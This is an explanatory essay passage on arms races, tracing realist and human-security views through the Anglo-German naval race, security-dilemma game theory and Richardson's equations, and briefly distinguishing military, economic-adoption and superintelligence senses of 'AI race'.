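# Realist and human-security perspectives on military technology races

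## What an arms race is and whose security it concerns

An arms race is an unusually fast build-up of weapons by rivals, each arming in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. People have argued for more than a century about whether such races prevent war or cause it, and they often fail to address each other's arguments because they disagree about whose safety should improve. Realists, who explain world politics by states' efforts to get security or power with no authority above them, look mainly at what happens to the states. Writers on human security look at what happens to the people living in them. Both groups now apply their ideas to competition in artificial intelligence (AI).

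Rival communities have armed against each other since antiquity, but Joseph Maiolo, in his introduction to Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016), dates the arms race proper to the nineteenth century, when steam, steel, railways and telegraphs began to change warfare so fast that armies and navies felt they had to keep pace with likely enemies. Nobody is sure who first borrowed the word "race" from sport, or in which language. Maiolo traces its use in the British House of Commons to 20 March 1894 and to William Randal Cremer, a Radical member who campaigned for settling international disputes by arbitration. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Cremer protested against a "mad race of naval expenditure".

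Four years earlier, when the government proposed an extra £21 million for the navy, Cremer had warned that other countries would copy the example. Now France, Russia, Germany and Italy had built more ships, and supporters of a larger navy cited those ships as the reason to vote another £3 million. He expected the same demand again within five years. He also brought a protest signed by 470 officers of workers' organisations (thirteen others had refused to sign because they thought the spending would create jobs). The minister who answered him shared his dislike of militarism but still wanted the ships. He said that a navy that was supreme at sea was a defensive force and allowed Britain to stay out of the quarrels of the Continent. Hansard records another member complaining two years later that British increases "provoked counter-increases" abroad, in a "race to universal ruin".

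According to Maiolo, Victorian liberals such as Cremer and Richard Cobden shared a second grievance with socialists on the Continent. They thought heavy arms spending took wealth away from social goods and productive investment. This objection is at least as old as the phrase "arms race".

### Telling a race from routine modernisation

Cold War scholars tried to make the metaphor exact. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". This definition excludes much ordinary military growth. A government may buy weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it believes it needs a certain force whatever other states do. The United States Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reference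 to any other power, so Huntington did not count its growth as part of a race. Britain combined the two approaches, setting its number of battleships by a ratio to its rivals' fleets and its number of cruisers by what it thought a scattered empire required.

The rivals must also be building forces they could use against each other. Nobody can match army divisions against battleships, as Huntington put it, but the weapons need not be alike. One side can build fighter planes to compete with the other's bombers. Each government responds to what it believes about the other, which may be badly wrong. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

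Reciprocity is probably the hardest part to prove in a particular case. Maiolo lists three explanations for arms races, which can all be true at once: governments react to each other, new technology creates opportunities they dare not ignore, and soldiers, manufacturers and politicians at home have their own reasons to want more weapons. A build-up that began as a response to a rival can continue in order to protect the jobs it created.

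An arms race also differs from routine procurement in its pace. Every armed force replaces worn-out equipment and buys newer models. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, whose framework Maiolo and his fellow editors recommended to their contributors, call this "maintenance" and reserve "arms race" for rivals who are "going flat out or almost flat out". Michael Wallace quantified the difference in a 1979 article. According to Paul Scharre's summary of Wallace's figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 or 25. Spending doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 per cent, a little over seven at 10 per cent, and about three at 25 per cent. Wallace also required the growth to be simultaneous, the rivals to be roughly comparable in strength, and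 the pressure to come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics.

Other scholars set a different threshold or give no figure, and Maiolo doubts that anyone can say exactly where routine upgrading stops. Looking at *what* the rivals are competing in reveals another problem with using money as the measure.

### Races in numbers and races in quality

A state can become stronger by adding to the forces it has or by replacing them with something better. Most arms races involve both, but Huntington thought the two kinds worked very differently.

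France and Germany raced mainly in numbers of soldiers between 1871 and 1914. Huntington wrote that the issue in such a race is "How much?" Germany added 25,000 men to its army in 1880 and justified the increase by pointing to military reforms in other countries. In 1889 France reorganised its army and made far more young men liable to serve, and in 1890 Germany added another 20,000.

In an arms race over quality, the question is how soon a country can build a new kind of weapon. In 1852 the British navy had 73 sailing ships of the line, the largest warships of the day, and France had 45. France put its effort into steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. Britain's remaining lead in sailing ships had lost much of its value. France then moved first to ironclads (wooden or iron ships with armour plate), and by May 1861 it had fifteen finished or under construction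 against Britain's seven. Britain had the larger industry and caught up, and by 1866 it led by nineteen ironclads to thirteen. Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A country that is far behind in one kind of ship gets another chance when a new kind appears.

The two kinds of race also burden the public differently. Adding more soldiers and more ships of the same type steadily moves people and money out of civilian life. When a new weapon replaces an old one, people and money move largely between parts of the armed forces, and Huntington found that budgets often did not rise unless a government insisted on keeping the old weapons as well. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, the years in which Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship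 armed entirely with heavy guns that made every earlier battleship look obsolete.

Applying Wallace's test to those budgets would show no arms race on the British side, just as the competition with Germany was restarting on much more even terms. Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but by 1908 it had authorised only twelve Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. A definition based on spending alone would leave out some of the most famous arms races, so "faster than normal" has to cover how quickly rivals replace their weapons as well as how quickly their numbers and budgets grow.

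### Whose security?

Judging whether an arms race makes anyone safer requires specifying whose security is at issue, which security scholars call the *referent object*. In *The concept of security*, David Baldwin (1997) argued that the same basic concept can apply to an individual, a family, a society, a state, the international system or humanity as a whole. He also complained that people who set out to "redefine" security are usually arguing about which values of which people deserve protection, or about what threatens them. The first is a dispute about priorities and the second is about facts, and arguments over arms races include many disputes of both kinds.

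For realists, the referent object (the thing to be secured) is the state. They start from *anarchy*, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than disorder. A state that fears its neighbour has no police to call, as a citizen would, and must rely on its own strength and any allies it can find. Neorealists, who explain the behaviour of states by this condition, treat security as a state's most important goal and measure it by whether the state keeps its territory and independence. Realists can still care about the people inside the state, since they see it as the framework of order on which those people depend. They can also accept that more weapons do not always help, because many of the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma.

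Writers on human security treat the person as the referent object and the state as a means of protecting people's lives, livelihoods and dignity. The idea became prominent through the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994*, which equated security "with people rather than territories, with development rather than arms". On this view, hunger, disease and repression can make people insecure just as a foreign army can. A country may be safe from invasion while many of its inhabitants are in danger, sometimes from their own government.

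An invented example shows how much the two verdicts can differ. Two hostile countries, Arlen and Borra, have 500 missiles each. Each responds to the other by adding 10 per cent a year, and both stop when they reach 1,000 after a little over seven years. Thirty years pass without a war. To pay for the missiles, both governments close a quarter of their rural clinics. In the sixth year, an explosion at a missile-fuel factory in Arlen kills 340 people.

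A realist adviser in Arlen would say that the country kept its territory and independence beside a dangerous neighbour, and that Borra never gained an advantage worth attacking for. On this view, the policy succeeded if the missiles deterred an attack. The adviser may still regret the explosion, and may regret the expense, particularly if 500 missiles on each side would have kept the peace just as well, but neither changes the adviser's judgement of whether Arlen was secure.

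An analyst of human security would count the explosion and the closed clinics as failures *of security*, because the people who died needed protection that the steady ratio of missiles did not give them. The peace still had value, since a war would have killed people as well. Suppose that the closures killed 300 people a year in Arlen for 25 years, which brings the total to 7,840 when the factory deaths are included. Suppose also that a war would have killed 200,000 of Arlen's people. Then, counting deaths alone, the build-up saved more people than it killed only if it cut the chance of war over the thirty years by more than about four percentage points (7,840 divided by 200,000). It may have done so, but thirty years of peace cannot prove it, since the two countries might have stayed at peace anyway. The calculation also omits people who survived in worse health or lost a livelihood, whom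 an analyst of human security would want to count.

So the two disagree about what to measure, and they may also disagree about whether the missiles prevented anything. More evidence could in principle settle the second disagreement but not the first.

### Three things people mean by "AI competition"

With AI there is an extra source of confusion, because people use "the AI race" for at least three different contests.

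One contest is military. It includes *autonomous weapon systems*, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and *decision-support systems*, software that proposes targets or actions to a human who then decides. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe the aim as turning advances in AI into a military and intelligence advantage, through faster analysis and decisions as well as new weapons. This contest most resembles the naval races, although AI systems are much harder to count than ships. Scholars dispute whether it meets the definition of an arms race, and Scharre argued in 2021 that it did not.

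Another is the effort to put AI to use across a whole economy. Here AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre compares to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Such technologies alter the balance of power slowly, through their effect on wealth. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. China's "AI Plus" initiative is part of this kind of effort. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes it as supporting the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care. A hospital that adopts AI in Shanghai takes nothing away from one in Chicago. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites McKinsey survey figures showing that the share of organisations using AI rose from 19 to 56 per cent in Greater China and from 16 to 57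 per cent in North America. Large gains of similar size would be a bad result for both sides in a naval race, but they are a fairly good one here.

The remaining contest is to be first to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes this contest from the military use of "narrow" AI, which works only within particular domains. The usual first goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Competitors hurry because each generation of AI may help to build a better one, so a small lead could become enormous. Some writers think that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,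 which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, have also said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

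The contestants also differ, with armed forces competing over weapons and whole economies over adoption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the actual AGI race as mostly among companies headquartered in the United States.

Kahl and Mitre also distinguish a competition to supply the world's chips, data centres and technical standards, and a "race to the bottom" in which haste leads everyone to cut corners on safety. Chips and data centres matter mostly for adoption, though armies and AGI developers need them too, and corner-cutting can happen in any of the three contests. The contests also share much of their technology, so a company may sell the same model to a factory and an army while using it to speed up research on its successor. They differ most in what winning would mean. Maiolo points out that arms races, unlike athletic races, have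 no clear finish line. Adoption has none either, but people who want to reach superintelligence first generally believe that their race does.

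## Realism: why states that want only safety arm against each other

Two governments that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist John Herz called this the *security dilemma* in 1950. He described a vicious circle in which groups that fear attack gather power to protect themselves, making their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst too. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time. According to *‘To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place’* (2008), he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming the suspicion that the dilemma produced. Realists still disagree about whether statesmen can overcome it.

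### From anarchy to arms

The argument starts from anarchy, the lack of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of neorealism, thought this condition pushed very different states into similar behaviour, because a monarchy and a republic both have to look after themselves.

Waltz also assumed that states seek at least to survive, because a state that no longer exists cannot pursue any other goal. They may want more, but the argument works even if they want only survival.

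No government can know for certain what other governments want. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Even accurate knowledge would go out of date, because leaders who sincerely accept things as they are cannot bind their successors to do the same, as Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

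This uncertainty would matter much less if a state could protect itself with weapons that were useless for attack. A householder can put bars on the windows, Jervis wrote, without alarming anyone except criminals. Britain had no such option at sea. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. (How far defence and attack overlap depends on the technology and geography of the time.)

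When a government buys weapons for its own safety, its neighbours face more weapons but have no better information about what they are for, so they buy more too. Even if no government is greedy, stupid or fond of war, every state ends up spending a lot of money and may be no safer than before.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, follows the same reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author wrote that Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built one, while Russia would gain "a considerable offensive advantage" if it alone did. If both built one, they would waste their money, but Britain would avoid the worst case, so he favoured building. Jervis noted that the author never mentioned the possibility of neither side building.

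### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Jervis used two games to work out when states could avoid arming against each other. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a worse but surer meal, and the others get nothing. Staying at one's post represents not arming. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each side would most like to arm while the other does not. The table ranks the outcomes of each game for a state, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

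| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms and its rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both states arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | 4 | 4 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt differ only in how states rank their top two outcomes, but the results are very different. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. Two rational states therefore both arm and get their third choice, although they could have had their second if neither had armed. They have a reason to cooperate only if they expect to keep meeting, because each can then punish the other for cheating. In the Stag Hunt, both states most prefer that neither arms, and a state that trusts its rival enough will hold back. That trust is fragile, because a state that voices doubts about its rival gives the rival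 a reason to doubt it in return.

The more a state stands to lose, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose a state values the four outcomes of the Stag Hunt, from best to worst, at 4, 3, 2 and 1. On average, it gains by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than 50 per cent. Now suppose a rival who armed alone could conquer it, so that the worst outcome is worth −5 instead of 1. The state now needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, although it is just as peaceful as before.

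Jervis thought fear of this worst outcome drove the security dilemma more than anything else. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel to see whether trouble on the Continent was serious. Austria had strong powers all around it and felt it could not wait, so it claimed a right to supervise its neighbours' affairs.

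States can often take some risks because they are hard to destroy, and Jervis gave this as one of the main reasons international life is not worse. "People are easy to kill," he wrote, but states are less vulnerable than people in a state of nature. He quoted Adam Smith's reply, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation," to a friend who feared that war would ruin England.

The remark distinguishes the survival of a state from the survival of its people. A state that can survive a heavy blow has less reason to fear its rivals, which makes its neighbours safer too. But it can survive the blow partly because it can lose a great many people and still exist. Britain and France came through the First World War as independent great powers. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose, 2014) puts the casualties of that war at nearly 40 million.

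### Where realists divide

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, traced the struggle for power largely to the lust to dominate that he saw in human nature. If he was right, states arm to dominate others as well as out of fear, so reassuring them will only partly curb their arming.

Waltz moved the main cause from human nature to anarchy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) notes that he referred to the security dilemma only in passing. Charles Glaser was among those who later built it into the theory, which produced *defensive realism*. Defensive realists think that a state can acquire too much power for its own good, because other states will arm or form alliances against it. Restraint may then be the safest policy. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States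 and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nearly all missile defences, because each side's defences would have threatened the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and so encouraged it to build more missiles. The two states remained enemies, and each signed for its own security.

*Offensive realists*, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, accept the same premises but draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that because a state can never know how much power will be enough, or what its rivals will want in ten years, it should become as strong as it can and take power from others when the likely losses are acceptable. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialised nation-states. But anarchy is no longer his whole explanation. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) attributes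 the dominance of war mainly to the nature of politics, which he regards as fundamentally a matter of conflict. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, relies on the structure of the international system and is almost as pessimistic. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

The two camps disagree most about whether a government can learn enough about a rival to risk restraint. Offensive realists say it should prepare for the worst if it cannot. Glaser rejects this advice even when the uncertainty is real, because a government that always assumes the worst will adopt policies that are too provocative and will sometimes make an enemy of a state that meant no harm.

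### When restraint calms a rival and when it invites attack

In what Jervis called the *spiral model*, frightened states make each other more frightened. He contrasted it with the *deterrence model*, in which the rival wants to expand. Glaser calls such a state "greedy" if it has reasons to expand besides its own security. Restraint may calm a frightened state, but a greedy one will see it as an opportunity to expand.

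Nazi Germany is the usual example of a greedy state. According to Maiolo, Washington and Moscow both concluded from the 1930s that they must outgun potential enemies, and during the Cold War each blamed the arms race on the other's political system. Randall Schweller has argued that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, since its neighbours are right to be afraid. Glaser disagrees, noting that a greedy state may also seek security.

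A rival's new missiles look much the same whether it wants only safety or plans to attack. One common explanation for the arms spiral is psychological. Leaders know they mean no harm, assume everyone else knows it too, and conclude that a rival who arms against them must be hostile. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Andrew Kydd (1997) found that even perfectly rational leaders would not avoid this trap.

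In Kydd's model, each state is either greedy or seeks only security. Neither knows which kind the other is, or how dangerous it appears to the other. If a government were certain that its rival thought it harmless, it could only attribute the rival's build-up to greed. If the rival may be afraid, the build-up is weaker evidence of greed. But some peaceful states are trusting enough not to build, so a state that does build is still more likely to be greedy than one that does not. When both states build, each therefore becomes more suspicious of the other, even if neither has made a mistake.

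For the same reason, a state can show that it is peaceful by not building. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose a great deal from arms racing and war, are especially likely to do this. The concession has to carry some risk, because even a greedy state would give up something of no military value, and other states would learn nothing from it. But if the concession is too large, a peaceful state cannot safely make it. Rosato's doubts apply even to a well-chosen concession, because it can reveal only what the present government wants.

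### Richardson's equations

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to describe this process with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons. *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost and burden of each state's own weapons slow its buildup, and *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make each state arm even if its rival had no weapons. The two arsenals settle at a steady level only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the slowing effect of cost and burden outweighs the states' reactions to each other.

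Suppose that *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10, that time is measured in years, and that both states start with no weapons. If neither reacts to the other (*k* = *l* = 0), each settles at 10 units. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, each settles at 20, and if *k* = *l* = 0.9, each settles at 100. Raising *k* and *l* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the states less than twice as reactive but their arsenals five times as large, and 90 of each side's 100 units exist only because of the other side's weapons. At *k* = *l* = 1, neither arsenal settles, and each state adds 10 units a year indefinitely. Above 1, both states build faster and faster.

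Because the condition depends on *k* multiplied by *l*, a race can settle even when one state reacts strongly, provided the other reacts weakly enough. If *k* is 1.5 and *l* is 0.5, the product is 0.75, which is below 1, and the race settles with 100 units for the state that reacts strongly and 60 for the other.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in these equations react automatically and cannot choose to stop or to attack. Models based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma do include choices, but the weapons in them never accumulate and nobody can use them. In Fearon's own model, states choose in each period whether to build and whether to attack, and their weapons accumulate. He first considers two identical states, either of which would take over the other if it could. If they are patient enough and weapons are cheap enough compared with the gains from conquest,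 they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. They then stop, without having to sign a treaty or trust each other. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, at three if it needs one and a half times as many, and at eleven if it needs only 1.1 times as many.

Fearon also considered a greedy state facing one that wanted only security. On average the security seeker armed more, because it needed weapons to deter an attack, while the greedy state had no use for an army that could not gain it anything. If he is right, comparing how many weapons states build is a poor way to tell which one is the threat.

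### The Anglo-German naval race

Historians know much about what the British and German governments intended before 1914, so their naval race is a useful test of these ideas. In June 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, soon to head Germany's Imperial Navy Office, wrote that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. Under the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany aimed to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). According to Matthew Seligmann's chapter for Mahnken and colleagues, Tirpitz hoped to make this affordable by concentrating the fleet in the North Sea, where simpler and cheaper battleships would do, while Britain had to keep ships all over the world.

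Much of what followed fits the security dilemma. Jervis quotes Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring British forces any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right, but he overlooked a threat the Germans could see. The British navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade whenever the two countries quarrelled. By 1909 the Germans feared a sudden British attack on their fleet, and the British suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. Britain had ordered two capital ships (battleships or battle cruisers) in 1908–09. It ordered eight the following year, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare.

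Britain and Germany could not agree on who should move first in their naval negotiations. In 1909, according to Brose, Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a war on the Continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and would not in any case give a promise that left Germany free to defeat France and Russia. The talks ended in 1912 without an agreement.

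Meanwhile the ships became much more expensive. HMS *Dreadnought* had cost £1.78 million, and HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, about eight years later, cost £3.01 million. Seligmann reports that German naval spending rose by 105 per cent, from 233.4 million marks in 1905 to 478.9 million in 1914. British spending rose by 32 per cent, from £36.8 million in 1904–05 to £48.7 million in 1913–14. When war began, by Bönker's count, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz would have needed to reach two-thirds of the British total.

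Other parts of the story fit much less well. Germany wanted more than safety. Tirpitz meant the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power, which puts Germany closer to the greedy state of the deterrence model. Britain, for its part, was not simply responding to Germany. Bönker finds that until well after 1906, British naval policy had more to do with France, Russia and the defence of the empire. But the ships Britain built with those rivals in mind could threaten Germany just as easily. Richardson's two-state equations leave out this kind of spillover. Seitz and Ji (2025) warn of a modern version, in which weapons that two states develop against each other also threaten the nuclear forces of a third.

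The British navy was also less frightened than the theory might suggest. Admiral Sir John Fisher, its professional head from 1904, believed that Britain could build better ships faster than anyone else, and he wanted each new class to make foreign ships obsolete. When Tirpitz asked through a back channel in 1908 whether Britain would limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first". A navy that wanted only reassurance might have welcomed such a limit. Rear Admiral Edmond Slade, a former director of naval intelligence, saw little danger from the German battle fleet. He worried far more that Germany would arm merchant ships to attack British trade, though Tirpitz spent very little on this.

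Tirpitz's naval buildup is also hard to explain with Mearsheimer's theory. In 2001 Mearsheimer wrote that states do not start arms races that are unlikely to improve their position. Seligmann quotes the passage and answers that Germany did start such a race, spending billions of marks on ships it hardly dared to use and ending up in a weaker position.

It is harder to say what restraint would have achieved, because neither side really tried it. British naval spending fell until 1908–09, but Britain also launched the *Dreadnought* in those years, which German planners could not have seen as conciliatory. The laws Germany passed in 1906 and 1908 to build more ships are therefore weaker evidence for the deterrence model than they appear. Britain proposed a freeze on warship building in 1907, and Winston Churchill, then navy minister, suggested a year's pause in 1913. Either would have preserved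 the British lead, so in Kydd's terms Britain gave up too little in these offers to prove anything about its intentions.

The race slowed before the war mainly because Germany could not pay for it. The British government raised new taxes in its "People's Budget" of 1909. Until 1913 the German government could tax only consumption, and Brose writes that it borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts. After a crisis with France over Morocco in 1911, Germany put its army first. It started two capital ships a year instead of four, and its shipbuilding budget fell by 15 per cent. In 1913 it spent £78.3 million on the army and £23.8 million on the navy, while Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy alone. David Stevenson, a co-editor of Mahnken and colleagues, finds that the two governments were tacitly settling into a ratio of three British capital ships to two German ones.

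Richardson's drag term describes this fairly well, but the two-state model doesn't show where the money went. Germany was now competing on land with France and a recovering Russia, so it was no less afraid than before, but it now feared these rivals most.

### Explanations from inside the state

If fear of other states cannot fully explain Tirpitz, perhaps German politics can. Critics have long suspected arms manufacturers of promoting arms races. Philip Noel-Baker argued in 1936 that private firms exploited international conflicts to sell munitions, and President Eisenhower warned in 1961 of the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex. Krupp, which made guns for the German fleet, campaigned for naval expansion alongside the Navy League. But Epkenhans (2000), in *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914*, concluded that politics and military officials defined the race.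 Industry probably mattered more once the race was under way. Bönker notes that in both countries any substantial cut would have hurt the industries that built the ships, and that public enthusiasm for the fleets made it even harder to cut back.

The armed services had interests of their own, and some historians think Tirpitz chiefly wanted to raise the standing of his department. Eckart Kehr, writing in the 1920s, argued that the landed aristocracy felt threatened by industrial society and used the navy to hold on to power. In his account, manufacturers got contracts, workers got a patriotic cause, and the landowners kept their privileges.

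Realists can reply that this is a theory about Germany, and that Britain built even more ships under a very different political system. They can add that a navy league needs a foreign navy to point to. Seligmann finds some merit in all these explanations but thinks the desire for leverage over other powers mattered most.

The reply only partly defends realism, because Tirpitz's plan was a poor answer to Germany's position in the world, and Germany's choice of it still needs explaining. Some scholars close to defensive realism accept this. Jack Snyder attributes overreach by states to domestic politics, and Stephen Van Evera attributes it to governments' failure to examine their own ideas. Realism then describes what a prudent state would do, and domestic politics explains why a particular state did something else. This division is sensible, but it also makes realism harder to prove wrong.

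Others attribute the momentum of arms races to technology itself. Solly Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to the British government, blamed the nuclear arms race on the technicians who kept devising new weapons. Brose calls technology the engine of the competition before 1914 but thinks rivalry and insecurity fuelled it. Battleship design before the war supports his view. It had changed little for a decade when Fisher decided to transform it, partly because he expected Britain to gain from the upheaval.

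South America also had a dreadnought race, but it slowed without any change in the technology. Brazil ordered three dreadnoughts from Britain in 1906, and Argentina and Chile then ordered two each. After Brazil ran into financial trouble and its foreign minister died in 1912, it cancelled the third ship, and Argentina slowed down too. Stevenson suspects that the race owed a good deal to personalities, which would count against the view that anarchy alone explains arms races.

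Alexander Wendt made a more fundamental objection in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He agreed that no authority stands above states but denied that this determines whom they fear. In his view, states come to see one another as enemies or friends through how they treat each other, and in principle these views can change. Britain's behaviour before 1914 gives him some support. The United States was also building a large modern navy, but in 1906 Britain accepted its claim to police Latin America, and Fisher began moving British warships home from the Caribbean. The British government evidently saw American battleships as less of a threat than German ones, though both could sink British ships.

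Realists can explain this too. Britain could not afford to compete with everybody, so it gave way to the United States, which was across an ocean, in order to face Germany, whose fleet was just across the North Sea. Realists can also return to Jervis's point about successors, that even a real friendship may not last. But a government has to judge how likely a friend is to turn hostile, as well as whether it could. Britain would have run out of money if it had armed against every navy that might one day become an enemy.

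## Offence, defence and the aircraft race between the world wars

A neighbour with a thousand concrete forts is less alarming than one with a thousand tanks, even if both governments are equally unfriendly. Jervis developed this observation into a theory in which two variables together affect how severe the security dilemma is. The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with defending and holding it, given the technology and geography of the time. *Distinguishability* is whether a government can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones.

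### Jervis's two variables

Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a pound to offset each pound its rival spends on offensive forces. Suppose fifty pence is enough. If one country spends an extra £100 million, its neighbour restores its safety with £50 million, the first country responds with £25 million, and the increases keep shrinking and total about £200 million. If offsetting each pound took £1.50, the responses would be £150 million, £225 million, £338 million and so on, with no natural stopping point.

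The timing question is whether states do better, with the forces they already have, by striking first or by waiting. If striking first wins, a crisis is dangerous even between two states that both want peace, because each risks defeat if the other attacks first.

Offensive and defensive weapons are easiest to tell apart at the extremes. A fixed gun cannot cross a border. Russia adopted a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder for any army, including its own, to supply an advance. Most weapons are more ambiguous. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could see that some things were clearly on one side, even without a precise dividing line. Most delegates at the interwar disarmament conferences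 agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to attackers, because attackers have to smash fortifications.

Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that countries in Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer invade.

### The four situations

Combining the two variables gives four situations.

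| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Severe dilemma: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | Milder dilemma: peaceful states can be safe with moderate forces |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay | No dilemma, and aggression rarely pays |

Peaceful states are worst off when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. They have to buy the same weapons an aggressor would, and they may have to strike first to keep what they have. Arms races are likely, and crises easily turn into wars.

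Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the case in which offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence is easier than attack. A government then learns little from the kinds of weapons its rival buys. It can learn something from the quantity, although a rival that buys a great deal may be frightened rather than greedy. Because defence is easier, the government can hold fewer arms than its rival and wait before responding to a build-up.

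When offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but attack is easier than defence, a peaceful state can buy defensive arms without alarming anyone. It has to watch its rivals closely, but it gets some warning if one starts buying offensive weapons. If defence is too expensive, it may buy offensive weapons after all, or even attack. If the weapons can be told apart and defence is easier, peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. An aggressor reveals its intentions by buying them, and every other state would gain from a treaty banning them.

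Jervis used Europe before 1914 to illustrate both the best and the worst of these situations. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defence so heavily that France and Germany could both have made themselves secure behind their own borders. But governments believed that attack would win quickly, so they armed for it and hurried to mobilise once war seemed likely. Governments act on what they believe the balance between offence and defence to be, and twenty years later many were wrong about aircraft too.

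### "The bomber will always get through"

Britain had long relied on the sea and its navy for protection, but aircraft could fly over both. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet set out a theory of strategic bombing (attacking a country's industry and cities rather than its armies). In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the leader of the British Conservatives, told the House of Commons that an enemy could attack any town within range of its airfields, and that "the bomber will always get through". Richard Overy, who wrote the chapter on aircraft for Mahnken and colleagues, thinks such claims exaggerated the danger to show how urgently the world needed disarmament.

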